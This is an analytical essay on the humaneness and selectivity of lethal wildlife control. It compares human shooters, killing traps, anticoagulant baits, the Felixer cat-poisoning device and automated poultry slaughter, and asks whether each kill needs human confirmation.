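How humanely an animal is shot depends greatly on the shooter. In *Helicopter shootings provide humane end for camels* (2014), Hampton explained that the shooter's identity and the local vegetation were the two most important influences on whether an animal in the camel study died at once. PestSmart's *NATSOP-HOR002 National Standard Operating Procedure*, the Australian procedure for shooting feral horses from the air, likewise states that humaneness depends on the skill and judgement of the shooter and pilot. After allowing for other factors, Aebischer and his co-authors estimated that stalkers on the ground hit deer with 95 per cent of their shots if they practised every week, and 79 per cent if they practised less than once a year.

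Distance and hurry make each other worse. When British stalkers had enough time, distance made no detectable difference to whether a hit killed the deer. When they were hurried, the probability of a kill fell with distance according to this equation, where *d* is the distance in metres:

P(kill, given a hit) = 47 / (47 + e^(0.014*d*))

By this formula, a hurried shot that hits fails to kill about 4 per cent of the time at 50 metres and about 26 per cent at 200 metres. This is the best evidence here of how pressure affects accuracy, but it concerns the seconds before a single shot, and an agency also needs to worry about pressure over a whole day. Cox and her co-authors describe one cull that aimed to remove as many deer as quickly as possible. Forsyth's team stopped culling after six hours each day.

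Movement and cover also affect whether a hit kills. In Britain, a hit killed 74 per cent of moving deer, compared with at least 90 per cent of those standing alert, and it killed 69 per cent of deer in thickets. By contrast, slaughtermen in British slaughterhouses shoot horses at very close range. In *Impact of Social Buffering and Restraint on Welfare Indicators* (2023), 98 per cent of 256 horses needed only one shot.

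Light was not an important factor in the British data, but only 14 of the shots were at night, so there is little evidence about night shooting. The researchers also found no effect of weather, which they explain by suggesting that stalkers may stay at home in conditions that would spoil their aim.

Even among similar shooters, the chance that a hit kills varies by species. A hit from a British stalker killed 99 per cent of muntjac but 88 per cent of red deer. The point of aim that is easier to hit may not be the more humane one. Stalkers hit 97 per cent of the deer they aimed at in the chest but only 85 per cent of those they aimed at in the head. Yet Baker's panel found a head shot more humane than a chest shot for rabbits, provided it landed where the shooter intended. NSW DPI's state procedure for camels, *NSWCAM SOP2 Aerial shooting of feral camels*, allows only head and chest shots.

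### What the records leave out

The best-documented shooters are probably better than most. The shooter in Forsyth's study had 23 years of accredited experience and more than 45,000 kills, and he knew that the researchers were recording his wounding rate. At Kosciuszko, an animal welfare group inspected the dead horses alongside the official veterinarians, and the shooters fired an average of 7.5 shots at each horse. These cases are reassuring about what people can do under supervision, but they are weak evidence of how an ordinary contractor performs on a routine job.

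The British volunteers were not supervised, but they came forward through the British Deer Society and personal contacts, and holders of the society's two higher qualifications fired nearly half of the shots. There is some reason to believe their reports, because their figure of 12 per cent for wounded red deer is close to earlier estimates of 10 to 14 per cent, two of which came from carcasses. But carcasses come only from recovered deer, so this agreement cannot confirm how many wounded deer got away. Aebischer and his co-authors also cite a study of hunters in Indiana that put the wounding rate for white-tailed deer at between 17 and 32 per cent. A device that wounds 5 per cent of animals would do worse than Forsyth's shooter but better than those hunters, so the relevant comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work at that site.

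The least documented part of human shooters' performance is how often they misidentify animals. The Kosciuszko assessors mention the accidental shooting of non-target species as a welfare concern, but the standard measures they list all describe what happens to the animals a shooter fires at, and none records whether the shooter fired at the right animal. Cox's crew took precautions. The thermal operator named the suspected species, and the shooter checked it through thermal binoculars. If trees hid the animal, the pilot flushed it out with the wind from the rotor. But the items the researchers list from their video do not include how often someone corrected a mistake or failed to.

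A count of wrong kills would not be enough either. If a shooter kills 198 deer and two wallabies, only one per cent of his kills are mistakes, but if he met just ten wallabies, he shot one in five of them. To compare him with a device, an agency needs to know how many non-target animals each encountered and how many each spared. A device that photographs every animal can supply both numbers, but shooters usually supply neither. Rules for aerial shooting in New South Wales made the figures harder to collect by preventing Forsyth's team from filming. Until agencies have such figures, nobody can say with confidence whether people or machines misidentify animals more often.

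### What a person on the spot contributes

The studies also undercount some good decisions not to shoot. The British forms covered only shots fired, so they leave out a stalker who lowers his rifle because a branch is in the way. Accounts of helicopter shooting include a few such decisions. Cox's crew left two pigs alone because of poor light and gave up on three deer that had crossed the area's boundary. At Kosciuszko, the crews waited at a height for horses to move away from campsites, huts and waterways before going in to shoot. In the three Australian deer operations, 24 to 31 per cent of the deer that observers saw were never shot at, but the figures do not separate animals that the shooter chose to spare from those that ran away.

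People can also notice dependent young. Under the New South Wales rules, Forsyth's crew had to shoot fawns before their mothers, and when they shot a female they searched nearby for any fawn she had left, so that it would die quickly rather than starve. An agency can protect most young animals without an observer by closing the programme during the breeding season, as all three operations in Hampton's deer study did. A person is still needed on site to notice young born outside the usual season, and chital deer can have fawns at any time of year.

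The largest measurable benefit is finishing off a wounded animal. British stalkers killed 125 of the 153 deer they had wounded, or 82 per cent, with a later shot. In the thermal study, the second crew member could follow the wounded animal while the shooter prepared to fire again. Finishing off an animal requires a person or machine present that can tell it is still alive, so a rule written in advance is not enough by itself.

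A person who is present may still fail to do these things. In one of the Australian deer operations, the helicopter sometimes moved on before the observer could confirm that an animal was unconscious. The rules for such work can require the crew to go back, and an inspector can check whether they did. If an agency wants to keep human confirmation for these benefits, it has to give the person enough time to look, permission to let the animal go, and the means to finish the killing.

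## Traps and poison baits that already kill unattended

Snap traps and poison baits also kill without anyone approving each death, so defenders of selective devices can cite them as a precedent. How good a precedent they are depends on what they do to animals and how much control people keep over them.

### How three methods select and kill

When an animal sets off a snap trap, a bar or jaw strikes its back, neck or skull and grips it. The last human decision is to set the trap, and that decision normally allows only one death, because the trap cannot strike again until someone resets it.

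A captive-bolt trap crushes the animal's skull with a metal rod. Self-resetting models, such as the Goodnature A24, are then ready for another animal. The lure, the trigger and the size of the entrance determine which animals the trap kills. The last human decision is again to set the trap, but that decision can now lead to a series of deaths, and nobody has to see the first dead animal before the trap kills another.

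Anticoagulant bait stops blood from clotting and poisons any animal that eats enough of it. A rat dies of internal bleeding after a few days. The last human decision is to put out the bait. A manager can remove a bait box but can hardly collect pellets that a helicopter has scattered over an island. A poisoned animal can also poison whatever eats it, without any further human decision.

The poison can last a long time. In July 2023 the US Fish and Wildlife Service spread brodifacoum, an anticoagulant, on Midway Atoll in the Pacific to try to eradicate mice. Antaky, Leinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Anticoagulant residues associated with an attempted rodent eradication*, found traces of it in some geckos, fish and birds throughout the following year. Traces do not mean that an animal will die. As a precaution, managers had moved the atoll's endangered ducks to another island, and they used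 the test results to help decide when to bring them back.

### An expert assessment of fourteen methods

De Ruyver, Baert and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing animal welfare impact of fourteen control and dispatch methods*, asked eight experts to grade ways of controlling or killing rats and mice in Belgium. The panel included a vet, a toxicologist and two professional pest controllers. The experts used the humaneness model that runs from 1A (best) to 8H (worst), first scoring each method alone and then agreeing on a grade.

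The panel scored captive-bolt traps 1A and snap traps 3C. It also placed electrocution traps among the methods that cause the least suffering, roughly level overall with a good snap trap. It rated anticoagulants among the worst, with a score of 8 for the period before the killing.

That 8 partly reflects how the panel divided a slow death into stages. Sharp and Saunders, who designed the model, had given anticoagulants a 1 for the same period because nothing happens to the animal until it eats the bait, and they counted the suffering after that as part of the killing. The higher score is therefore not evidence that anticoagulants are crueller than previously thought.

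The experts graded each method on the assumption that people used it correctly, and they considered only target animals. They warned that householders often put snap traps in the wrong place, buy weak ones or set a mouse trap for a rat. In those cases, they said, a snap trap could deserve a much worse grade. They also wanted more information about where to place captive-bolt traps, which were new to them.

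De Ruyver and colleagues report that anticoagulants make up most of the market, and that people tend to think poisons are more humane than traps. One likely reason is that people see the animals caught in traps, while many poisoned rodents die out of sight. If so, a method's wide acceptance is weak evidence of how much harm it does.

### Time limits and trap checks

The European Community, Canada and the Russian Federation set limits for killing traps in their *Agreement On International Humane Trapping Standards* (1998). A trap must make a stoat unconscious within 45 seconds, a marten within 120 seconds and any other listed species within 300 seconds. It passes if, in a test on at least 12 animals, at least 80 per cent lose consciousness in time and stay unconscious until they die. The parties planned to consider lowering the 300-second limit to 180 seconds, but according to *Updating the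 AIHTS Trapping Standards to Improve Animal Welfare* (Proulx, Cattet and colleagues, 2020), they had not changed the thresholds since 1997.

The agreement lists 19 species, mostly animals trapped for fur, and leaves out rats and mice. Britain exempts ordinary snap traps for rats and mice from its own trap rules, and Proulx and colleagues believe that most other countries do not regulate them either. A voluntary German standard shows that stricter limits are practical. Traps in its top category must make 80 per cent of animals unconscious within 30 seconds and 90 per cent within a minute.

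A trap tested on 12 animals needs 10 successes to pass. Proulx and colleagues calculate that a trap that passes might fail in about half of all captures. This is a worst case, and their figure may be too pessimistic. By an exact binomial calculation, a trap that fails in 44 per cent of captures has about a one in 20 chance of passing.

Regular checks would limit the suffering when a trap fails to kill. Proulx and Rodtka found in *Killing Traps and Snares in North America* (2019) that most Canadian provinces and territories do not require trappers to check killing traps, and that nearly 35 per cent of American jurisdictions allow more than 24 hours between visits. An official in Alberta told Rodtka that checking times were irrelevant because the animals should be dead.

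Killing traps often fail to knock animals out quickly. Of 13 martens caught in the Conibear 120, a popular model, at least four were struck where the blow would not knock them out within three minutes. Trail cameras filmed a coyote that stayed conscious for 14 hours and 16 minutes in a neck snare, a wire noose that trappers sell and use as a killing device. Proulx and Rodtka want trappers to check every killing trap at least once every 24 hours, and preferably every 12. Near towns, they recommend checks every 12 hours so that trappers can free pets. For suburban traps that are hard to visit, they suggest an electronic monitor that may raise false alarms but never misses a capture.

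These visits are not per-kill confirmation, because the trap has already struck when the trapper arrives.

### The baiting of Macquarie Island

People brought rabbits, rats and mice to Macquarie Island, a sub-Antarctic island that is part of Tasmania, and the animals devastated its vegetation and seabirds. Tasmania's Parks and Wildlife Service tried to eradicate all three by dropping brodifacoum bait pellets from helicopters. Springer and Carmichael worked for the service, but their account of the operation, *Non-Target Species Management for the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2012), reports the service's mistakes in some detail.

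Bad weather stopped the first attempt in 2010, after crews had baited about a tenth of the island. Staff then found 960 dead birds, mostly scavengers. The Australian and Tasmanian governments reviewed the project and let it continue with more safeguards. Staff released a virus that killed most of the rabbits before the next baiting, so that scavengers would find fewer poisoned carcasses. Teams also searched the island for carcasses and buried them.

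| Birds found dead | After 2010 baiting (25 tonnes) | After 2011 baiting (305 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp gulls | 385 | 603 |
| Giant petrels | 323 | 439 |
| Skuas | 230 | 282 |
| Ducks | 22 | 135 |
| Unidentified | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 960 | 1,464 |

Crews spread about 12 times as much bait in 2011, but searchers found only about 1.5 times as many dead birds, even though they looked harder. The safeguards probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the virus, the carcass teams or an earlier start to the season.

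The true number of deaths was higher, because other animals ate some carcasses and some birds died at sea. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Managing the cost of pest eradication* reports that the breeding populations of both species of giant petrel fell by about 30 per cent. Searchers had identified only 38 dead southern giant petrels, so a count of bodies would have missed most of the harm to that species. The baiting did achieve its purpose, and the island has been free of all three pests since 2014. Some of its threatened petrels have recovered strongly.

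Nobody could have approved each of these deaths individually, since many of the birds died from eating poisoned rabbits. The governments' most useful control was the chance to review the results between the two baitings.

### The argument from precedent

A defender of selective devices can set out the argument in four steps:

1. People accept devices that kill whatever triggers them, with no person approving the individual death.
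2. A selective device works in the same way, except that it is more discriminating.
3. A device that works in the same way as another but is more discriminating needs no more human control.
4. Therefore a selective device does not need per-kill confirmation.

English law approves spring traps by make and does not require anyone to approve each death. *The Spring Traps Approval (England) Order 2018* lists the approved traps, with the species each may kill and often the kind of tunnel it needs. The A24 rat and stoat trap, for example, may kill stoats, rats, weasels, mice and edible dormice, as long as they can enter it only through a suitable artificial tunnel.

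The order also requires people to follow the manufacturer's instructions and to minimise the risk to non-target animals as far as practicable. The precedent for these traps is therefore conditional approval of a programme, and a manufacturer who relies on it should expect conditions at least as strict.

### Whether the precedent condemns the traps

People accept many practices they should not, so someone who thinks a person should approve each death can reply that traps and baits are wrong too, and that adding another unattended device would make matters worse.

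Some existing methods have plenty of evidence against them. Anticoagulants are common although they cause great suffering. Proulx and colleagues report that in Spain, snares meant to catch only foxes caused the largest share of recorded deaths of the endangered Iberian lynx. Even specialists in trapping want to ban some legal devices, and one paper is titled *Killing Neck Snares Are Inhumane and Non-Selective, and Should Be Banned*.

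However, all this evidence concerns suffering and the deaths of non-target animals. A captive-bolt trap that kills a rat at once, in a place no other animal can enter, causes neither. A critic who condemns that trap too must hold that a death without human judgement is wrong even when it is quick and the animal is the intended one. That position is consistent, but it would also rule out kitchen snap traps, and the critic would have to argue for it separately.

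The reply therefore works against an applicant who says only that agencies already use poison, but not against one who compares a device with a humane, well-placed trap. Poison can still be the right comparison even if it is a bad precedent. If an agency would otherwise lay bait, a device that kills fewer non-target animals with less suffering is an improvement, even for a committee that thinks the agency should never have used bait.

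### Tunnels and classifiers

Another reply is that people can inspect a trap's physical design more easily than they can inspect a classifier. Since 1957, Britain has required Fenn traps, a common type of spring trap, to be set in a suitable tunnel, according to the Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust's *Tunnel traps*. *Spring traps and the Law*, a guide by the campaign group Protect the Wild, says that the entrance to a weasel trap should be too narrow for a stoat. An inspector can measure the entrance with a ruler and will get the same result a year later.

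The English order approves copies of a listed trap if their construction, materials and force match the original, and someone can measure all three. But two Felixers can look identical and run different software, and examining that software won't reliably show which unfamiliar animal it would classify as a cat.

This is an advantage, but a tunnel that admits a rat also admits a native mammal of the same size. Even with a simple mechanism, an animal's behaviour can be hard to predict. The manufacturer of one squirrel trap expected a squirrel running up a pole to step on the trigger and receive a fatal blow. Proulx and colleagues report that in tests the squirrels moved too fast for the trap to hit them reliably in a vital place. Researchers had to add side wings and bait the trap with a pine cone so that the squirrel would stop with its head in the right position.

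So simple traps need tests with live animals too. Researchers sometimes wire a trap so that an animal can trigger it but the jaws cannot close, which is much like running a Felixer in camera-only mode. But a classifier has to deal with far more variation than a trap does, including animals and lighting that nobody tested.

The reply justifies longer trials for a classifier and an approval that names the software version, but it does not establish that a person must confirm each kill. A committee has good reason to prefer a narrow entrance to a classifier, or to require both, if the entrance would keep out every non-target species at the site. The classifier may be the better filter where target and non-target animals are the same size, because an entrance that admits one will admit the other.

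### Devices that move or learn

A fixed trap can kill only the animals that come to it. A device that moves can find many more, so a low error rate may still produce many deaths. The expected number of non-target deaths is

non-target deaths = non-target encounters × share of those encounters that end in death

Suppose that a trap encounters 10 non-target animals in a season and kills two of them, or 20 per cent, while an armed drone encounters 1,000 and kills ten, or 1 per cent. The drone is 20 times as discriminating but kills five times as many non-target animals. The third step of the argument fails here because a more discriminating device can still do more harm.

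If a device keeps learning after approval, its target profile may change, so the committee's test results may no longer describe the device in the field. Trap springs also weaken with use, but somebody can measure the force and replace the spring.

Both points count heavily against an armed drone or a device that retrains itself, but they count for little against a Felixer that stays where the ranger put it and runs the same software she tested. Aerial baiting already reaches across a whole island, and an agency can recall a drone but not poison pellets, so a defender of drones could fairly compare the two if baiting is the alternative. But at Macquarie the governments allowed baiting to resume only with new safeguards, after a review of the deaths, so the precedent does not support releasing a drone with no more control than a trap.

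## How a device that identifies its target compares

Anyone who defends a selective device by comparing it to the snap trap must also show that the device kills fewer of the wrong animals and causes no more suffering. The Felixer allows a fair test of that claim because researchers have run it in desert, forest and farmland and counted what it fired at. John Read, the ecologist who invented it and heads the company developing it, co-wrote at least two of the main studies, so results from other teams deserve extra weight.

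### How the Felixer picks out a cat

The basic Felixer has four laser rangefinders arranged in a diamond (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022, *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*). To count as a target, a passing animal must break the two middle beams at the same moment and at about the same distance from the machine. It must also pass under the top beam and break the bottom beam for no longer than a walking cat's legs would. The software also checks that the animal is moving at roughly the speed of a cat or a fox. These rules exclude most quolls, native carnivores that can weigh as much as a cat, because their short legs bring their bodies down into the bottom beam.

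If the animal meets every condition, the machine fires gel at its flank from up to four metres away. The gel contains 1080, a poison that stops cells from producing energy and works only if the animal swallows it. Cats groom themselves compulsively, so the method suits them even when they ignore baits because live prey is plentiful.

### The fenced paddock

*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) describes a six-week trial of 20 armed Felixers in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock in the South Australian desert. About 50 feral cats lived there, along with two reintroduced native marsupials, the burrowing bettong and the bilby. A neighbouring paddock with cats but no Felixers was the control.

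The devices recorded 43 cat passes and fired on 33 of them, or 77 per cent. On the other ten passes, the cat crossed at an angle or crouched. The devices hit at least three of these cats later. The researchers estimated from photographs of recognisable cats that the population fell by nearly two-thirds, from about 48 to 17. Cat track counts in the control paddock stayed steady.

The researchers inferred the 33 deaths from 33 firings. Only two of the six cats with radio collars appear to have triggered a device. The team found one dead the next day with dye from the gel on its fur, and the other too decayed to confirm what had killed it. For cats without collars, the evidence is that cameras never again photographed any of the 16 recognisable cats that the devices had hit or probably hit. (The paper's abstract gives 22, but its results section shows that this includes six cats that no device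 fired at.) Because the paddock was fenced, their disappearance is strong evidence that they died, although a cat could have climbed into the control paddock. The independent population estimate implies about 31 deaths, which supports the researchers' figure.

### What no errors in 1,024 encounters can establish

The devices did not fire at any of the 1,024 other things that passed them. That is an impressive result, but it does not establish an error rate of zero. The same kind of upper limit applies as for wounded deer in the helicopter studies. For *n* independent encounters, the limit *p* satisfies

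(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,024 encounters the limit is about 0.3 per cent.

The limit for animals is higher, because the 1,024 encounters included 201 with vehicles, 30 with people and 246 with things the researchers could not identify. The remaining 547 encounters were with identified animals and give a limit of about 0.55 per cent. That figure is still optimistic, because repeated passes by one animal are weaker evidence than passes by different animals. Birds made up 358 of the 547, and two devices accounted for 78 per cent of them, mainly because wagtails and a few other birds kept standing in front of the machines. The devices also recorded only one bilby, and a machine that fired at 95 per cent of bilbies would still have had a one in 20 chance of not firing at that one.

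A small error rate matters more where non-target animals are common. If a Felixer had 100 encounters with cats and 5,000 with other animals in a season, and fired in 60 per cent of the cat encounters and 0.3 per cent of the others, it would fire 60 times at cats and 15 times at other animals. One firing in five would be at a non-target animal, even though the device spared them in 99.7 per cent of encounters.

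Fifteen is the number at the upper limit, and the trial is equally consistent with a device that would make no mistakes at this site. A firing is also not a death. An animal may get little gel on its fur, lick off only some of it, or tolerate the poison. The number a committee needs is

non-target deaths per cat killed = (false firings × share of those animals that die) / (firings at cats × share of those cats that die)

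If 20 per cent of the 15 other animals and 90 per cent of the 60 cats died, the device would kill three other animals and 54 cats, or one other animal for every 18 cats. Both percentages are invented, and the death rate for other animals could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the species.

An acceptable limit should therefore depend on how many non-target animals live at the site. Before the trial, Moseby and colleagues decided to call it a success if the devices fired on fewer than 5 per cent of non-target passes. At the imaginary site, a device that barely met that standard would fire at nearly 250 non-target animals.

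### Tasmanian devils

The paddock trial could not show how a Felixer would respond to species that do not live in the desert. Rickards and colleagues ran Felixers in camera-only mode at ten field sites, nine of them in Tasmania, and in two wildlife parks. The devices classed only one of 507 passes by spotted-tailed quolls as a target, and none of 154 by eastern quolls. But they classed 23 per cent of 528 passes by Tasmanian devils as targets. The devil is an endangered carnivore that resembles a cat in size, outline and gait.

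The same devices classed only 48 per cent of cat passes as targets. At a site with ten devil passes for every cat pass, an armed Felixer with these error rates would fire at nearly five devils for each cat. The researchers concluded that users would have to change the device, or choose the place and season carefully, before they could run it safely among devils.

Most of those devils would probably survive. The LD50 of 1080 for devils, the dose that kills half the animals that take it, is 4.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The 8 milligrams in a cartridge would therefore kill about half of devils weighing 1.9 kilograms. Devils still dependent on their mothers weigh up to about 2.5 kilograms, and adults weigh considerably more. A second hit could kill a larger devil, but of 38 devils that the team could recognise in the wild, only two came past more than once. A survivor may still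 have seizures, retch, lose coordination, stop feeding, or lose the young in her pouch. Mammals usually clear the poison within about a day.

Other species have less protection. One cartridge holds the dose expected to kill half of wombats weighing about 5 kilograms, or half of eastern grey kangaroos weighing about 28 kilograms (the LD50). The devices classed three of 25 wombat passes and three of 45 eastern grey passes as targets, but these samples are too small to give reliable rates. Western grey kangaroos tolerate about 160 times as much 1080 for their weight as eastern greys do. The same sensor error could therefore be fatal in Tasmania but harmless in Western Australia, where some native plants contain similar toxins.

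The Felixer's record depends on its poison as well as its sensors. In the University of New South Wales press release *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats*, Moseby says that the gel can carry any toxin and suggests PAPP, a newer poison. An agency that changed the poison would need to reassess the risk to every species at its site, even if the sensors stayed the same.

### Longer trials in desert and forest

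*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* covers 30 months in the Strzelecki Desert, with up to nine devices and 4,642 trap nights (a trap night is one device running for one night). The devices did not fire in 99.93 per cent of 17,425 encounters with non-target animals and objects, which implies about 12 false firings. They fired on 292 of 1,144 cat passes, or about 24 for each false firing. This is better evidence than the paddock's clean record, because the larger number of encounters allows an estimate of the error rate rather than only an upper limit. At an error rate of 0.07 per cent, a device at the imaginary site would fire at three or four non-target animals instead of 15.

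In *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*, Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023) tested up to eight devices at a time in the jarrah forests of Western Australia. They worked for the state's conservation department and a regional land-management body, though Read reviewed their report. They tried two settings. The conservative one has stricter rules about an animal's height, speed and leg movements, so it should make fewer mistakes but miss more cats. Foxes were also targets.

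| Setting, with devices armed | Cat passes fired on | Fox passes fired on | Non-target passes fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 25 of 80 | 41 of 142 | 0 of 2,110 |
| Standard | 5 of 12 | 14 of 34 | 7 of 1,645 |

On the standard setting, the devices fired at more native animals than cats, although the false-firing rate was only 0.43 per cent. The seven native animals were four woylies (small marsupials related to the bettong), two western grey kangaroos and a tammar wallaby. The researchers think none of them was in danger of dying. An average woylie would have to swallow the gel from 19 cartridges to reach its LD50 (the dose that kills half the animals given it), and photographs suggest the gel touched only the woylies' tails.

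The Australian pesticides regulator allows a false-firing rate of up to 0.5 per cent, but it doesn't count firings at woylies and western grey kangaroos because they tolerate the poison 1080 so well. Excluding them lowers the device's rate from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to prevent deaths, but it leaves out most of the device's identification errors. A committee should ask for the full count as well, particularly if the agency may later change the poison or move the devices.

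Small faults in the set-up can also produce many errors. Wayne and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which a rock blocked one sensor, and Felixers classed 21 of 218 tammar passes as targets. Small dogs are also at high risk because they can pass under the top beam and 1080 is extremely poisonous to them. In the earlier trials that the team reviewed, Felixers classed three of 23 dog passes as targets. A trial that counts every firing at a cat as correct does not measure the risk to pets, because a pet cat fits the target profile as well as a feral one does.

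### Whether the devices reduce the number of cats

The argument that machines could end the killing sooner, with fewer deaths in total, depends on the machines reaching most of the cats. They did so inside the fenced paddock. Around the Strzelecki Desert site, cats were less active where Felixers operated than in a neighbouring area without cat control, but the Felixer area was partly enclosed and the other was open, which may explain some of the difference.

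In the open jarrah forest, the devices fired at 30 cats in four trials. Wayne and colleagues compared cat activity at each site with activity at a similar site without armed devices. The Felixer site did significantly better in only one trial, and much of that difference came from a rise in activity at the comparison site. In the trial in which the devices hit the most cats, 17, activity fell by 49 per cent, but it also fell by 44 per cent at the comparison site. After the team removed the devices, cat activity rose again and within about six weeks had passed the level at the comparison site. These results support the earlier worry that an agency in open country may have to keep killing cats indefinitely.

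### How a cat dies from the gel

The best timings come from Hodgens's 2019 study on Kangaroo Island, which Wayne and colleagues summarise. Felixers killed eight cats with tracking collars. The cats died between 1 hour 41 minutes and 25 hours 23 minutes after the device fired, and they travelled between 220 metres and 2.7 kilometres. Moseby says in the university's release that a cat sometimes dies within two hours of swallowing the gel, because the device can deliver more poison than a bait does.

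These times include the period before the cat licks its fur and the poison takes effect, so a cat that dies after 25 hours may not suffer for all 25. But the times are far longer than the seconds most animals in the helicopter studies took to become unconscious.

People who regard 1080 as inhumane can point to the signs of poisoning, which include retching, spasms and seizures. Its defenders can reply that an animal in a full seizure may be unconscious, and so suffer less than its movements suggest. That is plausible for the last stage of poisoning, but it does not apply to retching or loss of coordination while the cat is still awake, or to any return to consciousness between seizures. The dispute is therefore mainly about how long a poisoned cat stays conscious after it begins to feel ill.

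To grade the gel on the humaneness model, a panel would need observations of cats from the first signs of illness until they permanently lost consciousness. The Felixer trials were not designed to collect these. The paddock team checked its collars every three to five days, and the forest team relied on trail cameras. Pen trials could provide the observations, but researchers would have to poison cats deliberately to make them.

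Some target animals may become ill without dying, the poison's equivalent of wounding. Swallowing about a fifth of an 8-milligram dose would kill half of average-sized feral cats, so most direct hits probably kill. Wayne and colleagues checked this by calculating how likely each recognisable cat was to have stayed alive in the area without being detected by a camera. If cameras detect a cat on a fraction *p* of days, the probability of missing it for *d* days is (1 − *p*)^*d*. Cameras had detected one ginger cat on 33 of 402 days before a Felixer hit it, and did not detect it in the next 121 days. If the cat were still there, the probability of this would be about three in 100,000.

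The method works only for cats that the cameras photograph often. For another cat, which they detected on only two of 210 days, the same calculation gave 41 per cent. The method also cannot distinguish a dead cat from one that has left. The cameras photographed one cat alive after a Felixer had hit it in the face instead of the flank.

Foxes are a greater concern. The devices fired at more than 50 of them in the forest, with no sign that fox activity fell. Those foxes may have died and been replaced by others, or they may have licked off enough gel to become ill but not die. Wayne and colleagues suggest setting newer Felixers to ignore foxes unless someone shows that most of the foxes they hit die.

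### What a camera and classifier might change

The paddock, devil and forest trials all used Felixers without the image classifier that newer models have. Read told Wayne's team that this upgrade had solved the problem of slow-moving cats, which accounted for 5 to 10 per cent of recorded cat passes. The upgrade would help the device hit more cats, but the report comes from the developer and does not show whether the device would spare a devil. Rickards and colleagues recommend testing the new system on devils before anyone relies on it.

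A classifier could plausibly help, because a devil is much easier to tell from a cat in a clear photograph than with four laser beams. But the photographs are often unclear. In the forest trials, the researchers could not identify the animal in about 10 per cent of all detections, even after checking other cameras nearby. Most of these were probably small animals that a Felixer would ignore anyway. Still, a ranger who had to confirm each kill from such pictures would sometimes be unable to identify the animal.

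An agency can't assume that the new model will repeat either the successes or the errors of the older version. A classifier might remove most of the errors with devils but introduce errors with animals that the old rules reliably excluded. Before using the new model, an agency needs to test it in a camera-only trial, with enough encounters for each vulnerable species to make the rule of three informative. For example, lowering the upper limit on the error rate for one species to 1 per cent would take about 300 independent encounters with that species and no errors.

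### Person, trap and device side by side

The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from the jarrah forest, where Wayne and colleagues compared their results with earlier work using traps and baits. In 2018, the department's most experienced trappers had set leg-hold traps on raised platforms to keep native animals out. In 1,013 trap nights, they caught about six cats and 33 native animals. Of the native animals, 45 per cent were injured and four died, including two chuditch (a species of quoll) that staff had to put down.

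Baits were even less selective. In trials of a 1080 poison bait for feral cats, cats took about one bait in 1,000, while other animals took between 67 and 88 per cent. Many of those animals tolerate 1080, but up to 10 per cent of the 78 chuditch that removed baits may have taken a lethal dose.

The table below uses the forest figures for leg-hold traps and Felixers. Its figures for shooting and for traps that kill come from the studies of other species in the two previous sections.

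| Method | Wrong animals killed | Suffering per target death | Non-target deaths per target removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a rifle | No comparable data | Typically seconds to unconsciousness for deer, pigs and horses; no comparable data for cats | No comparable data |
| Trap that kills | No comparable data | Grade 1A (captive bolt) or 3C (snap trap) for rats; no comparable data for cats | No comparable data |
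| Leg-hold trap, then killing by a person | 4 of 33 native animals caught | Possibly hours in the trap before the killing; no comparable grade for cats | About 4 for 6 cats |
| Felixer | None expected among 7 native animals hit, in 3,755 encounters | About 2 to 25 hours from firing to death; no comparable data on severity | None expected for 30 cats hit |

The last row is based on lethal doses and photographs, because nobody followed the seven native animals to see whether they lived. The trap figures come from very few cats, and the two methods were used in different years. Even so, the difference is large enough to support the claim that a Felixer harms fewer native animals in this forest than a leg-hold trap does. The advantage over baits also looks substantial. Without a much better sensor, neither result would hold in areas where Tasmanian devils live.

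The evidence does not show that the Felixer is more humane for cats. A trapped cat may spend a night injured and frightened before someone shoots it, while a poisoned cat runs free but may be ill for hours. The comparison depends on how severe the poisoning is, which the trials did not measure. A well-placed bullet almost certainly kills faster than either method.

Nobody can yet compare how accurately Felixers and shooters identify their targets, because records from shooters are lacking. Moseby and colleagues say that no method of controlling cats except shooting is as selective as the Felixer. The lack of data matters less in the jarrah forest, where Wayne and colleagues consider shooting ineffective because thick cover hides the cats and access is poor. It matters much more on open farmland, where a competent shooter may be available. An agency that replaces her with a Felixer could make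 the cat's death slower without any proven benefit to other animals.

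## What automated slaughter shows

In most large poultry plants, a machine makes the cut that kills the bird, and nobody approves it for that particular bird. Plants under federal inspection in the United States slaughtered about 9.57 billion chickens in 2024, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Poultry Slaughter 2024 Summary* (2025). That averages about 300 a second. Anyone who defends a selective device can cite these plants as proof that the law already accepts killing by machine. But a slaughter line, unlike a snap trap or a Felixer, has people beside it whose job is to catch its failures.

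### From the crate to the scalding tank

Most American plants stun birds in electrified water, according to *The Welfare of Birds at Slaughter*, a report by the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group. Workers lift each live chicken from its crate and hang it by the legs from a moving line of metal shackles. The line drags the birds' heads through the water, and the current should make them unconscious. Rails then guide each neck against a spinning blade. A worker standing past the blade cuts any missed birds by hand. The birds bleed as they travel, and the line then dips them in scalding water to loosen their feathers.

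A failure at one step makes the next more likely to fail. A bird that lifts its head may pass over the electrified water without being stunned, and a conscious bird is more likely to pull its neck away from the blade. If the blade misses, only the worker can keep the bird from entering the scalding tank alive.

In gas stunning, the birds enter a chamber of gas in their crates or on a belt, and workers shackle them only after they are unconscious or dead. The Animal Welfare Institute notes that people generally consider this more humane, because nobody hangs a conscious bird upside down. It also removes the one step where a worker handles each bird while it is awake. Less human contact with each bird probably means less suffering here.

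| Step in a water-bath plant | What a person decides about the individual bird |
|---|---|
| Shackling | Whether to hang the bird or remove it as dead or unfit |
| Water bath | Nothing, unless someone is checking the stunning |
| Automatic neck cutter | Nothing |
| Human back-up | Whether the bird needs a cut by hand |
| Scalding tank | Nothing, unless someone sees a live bird and stops the line |

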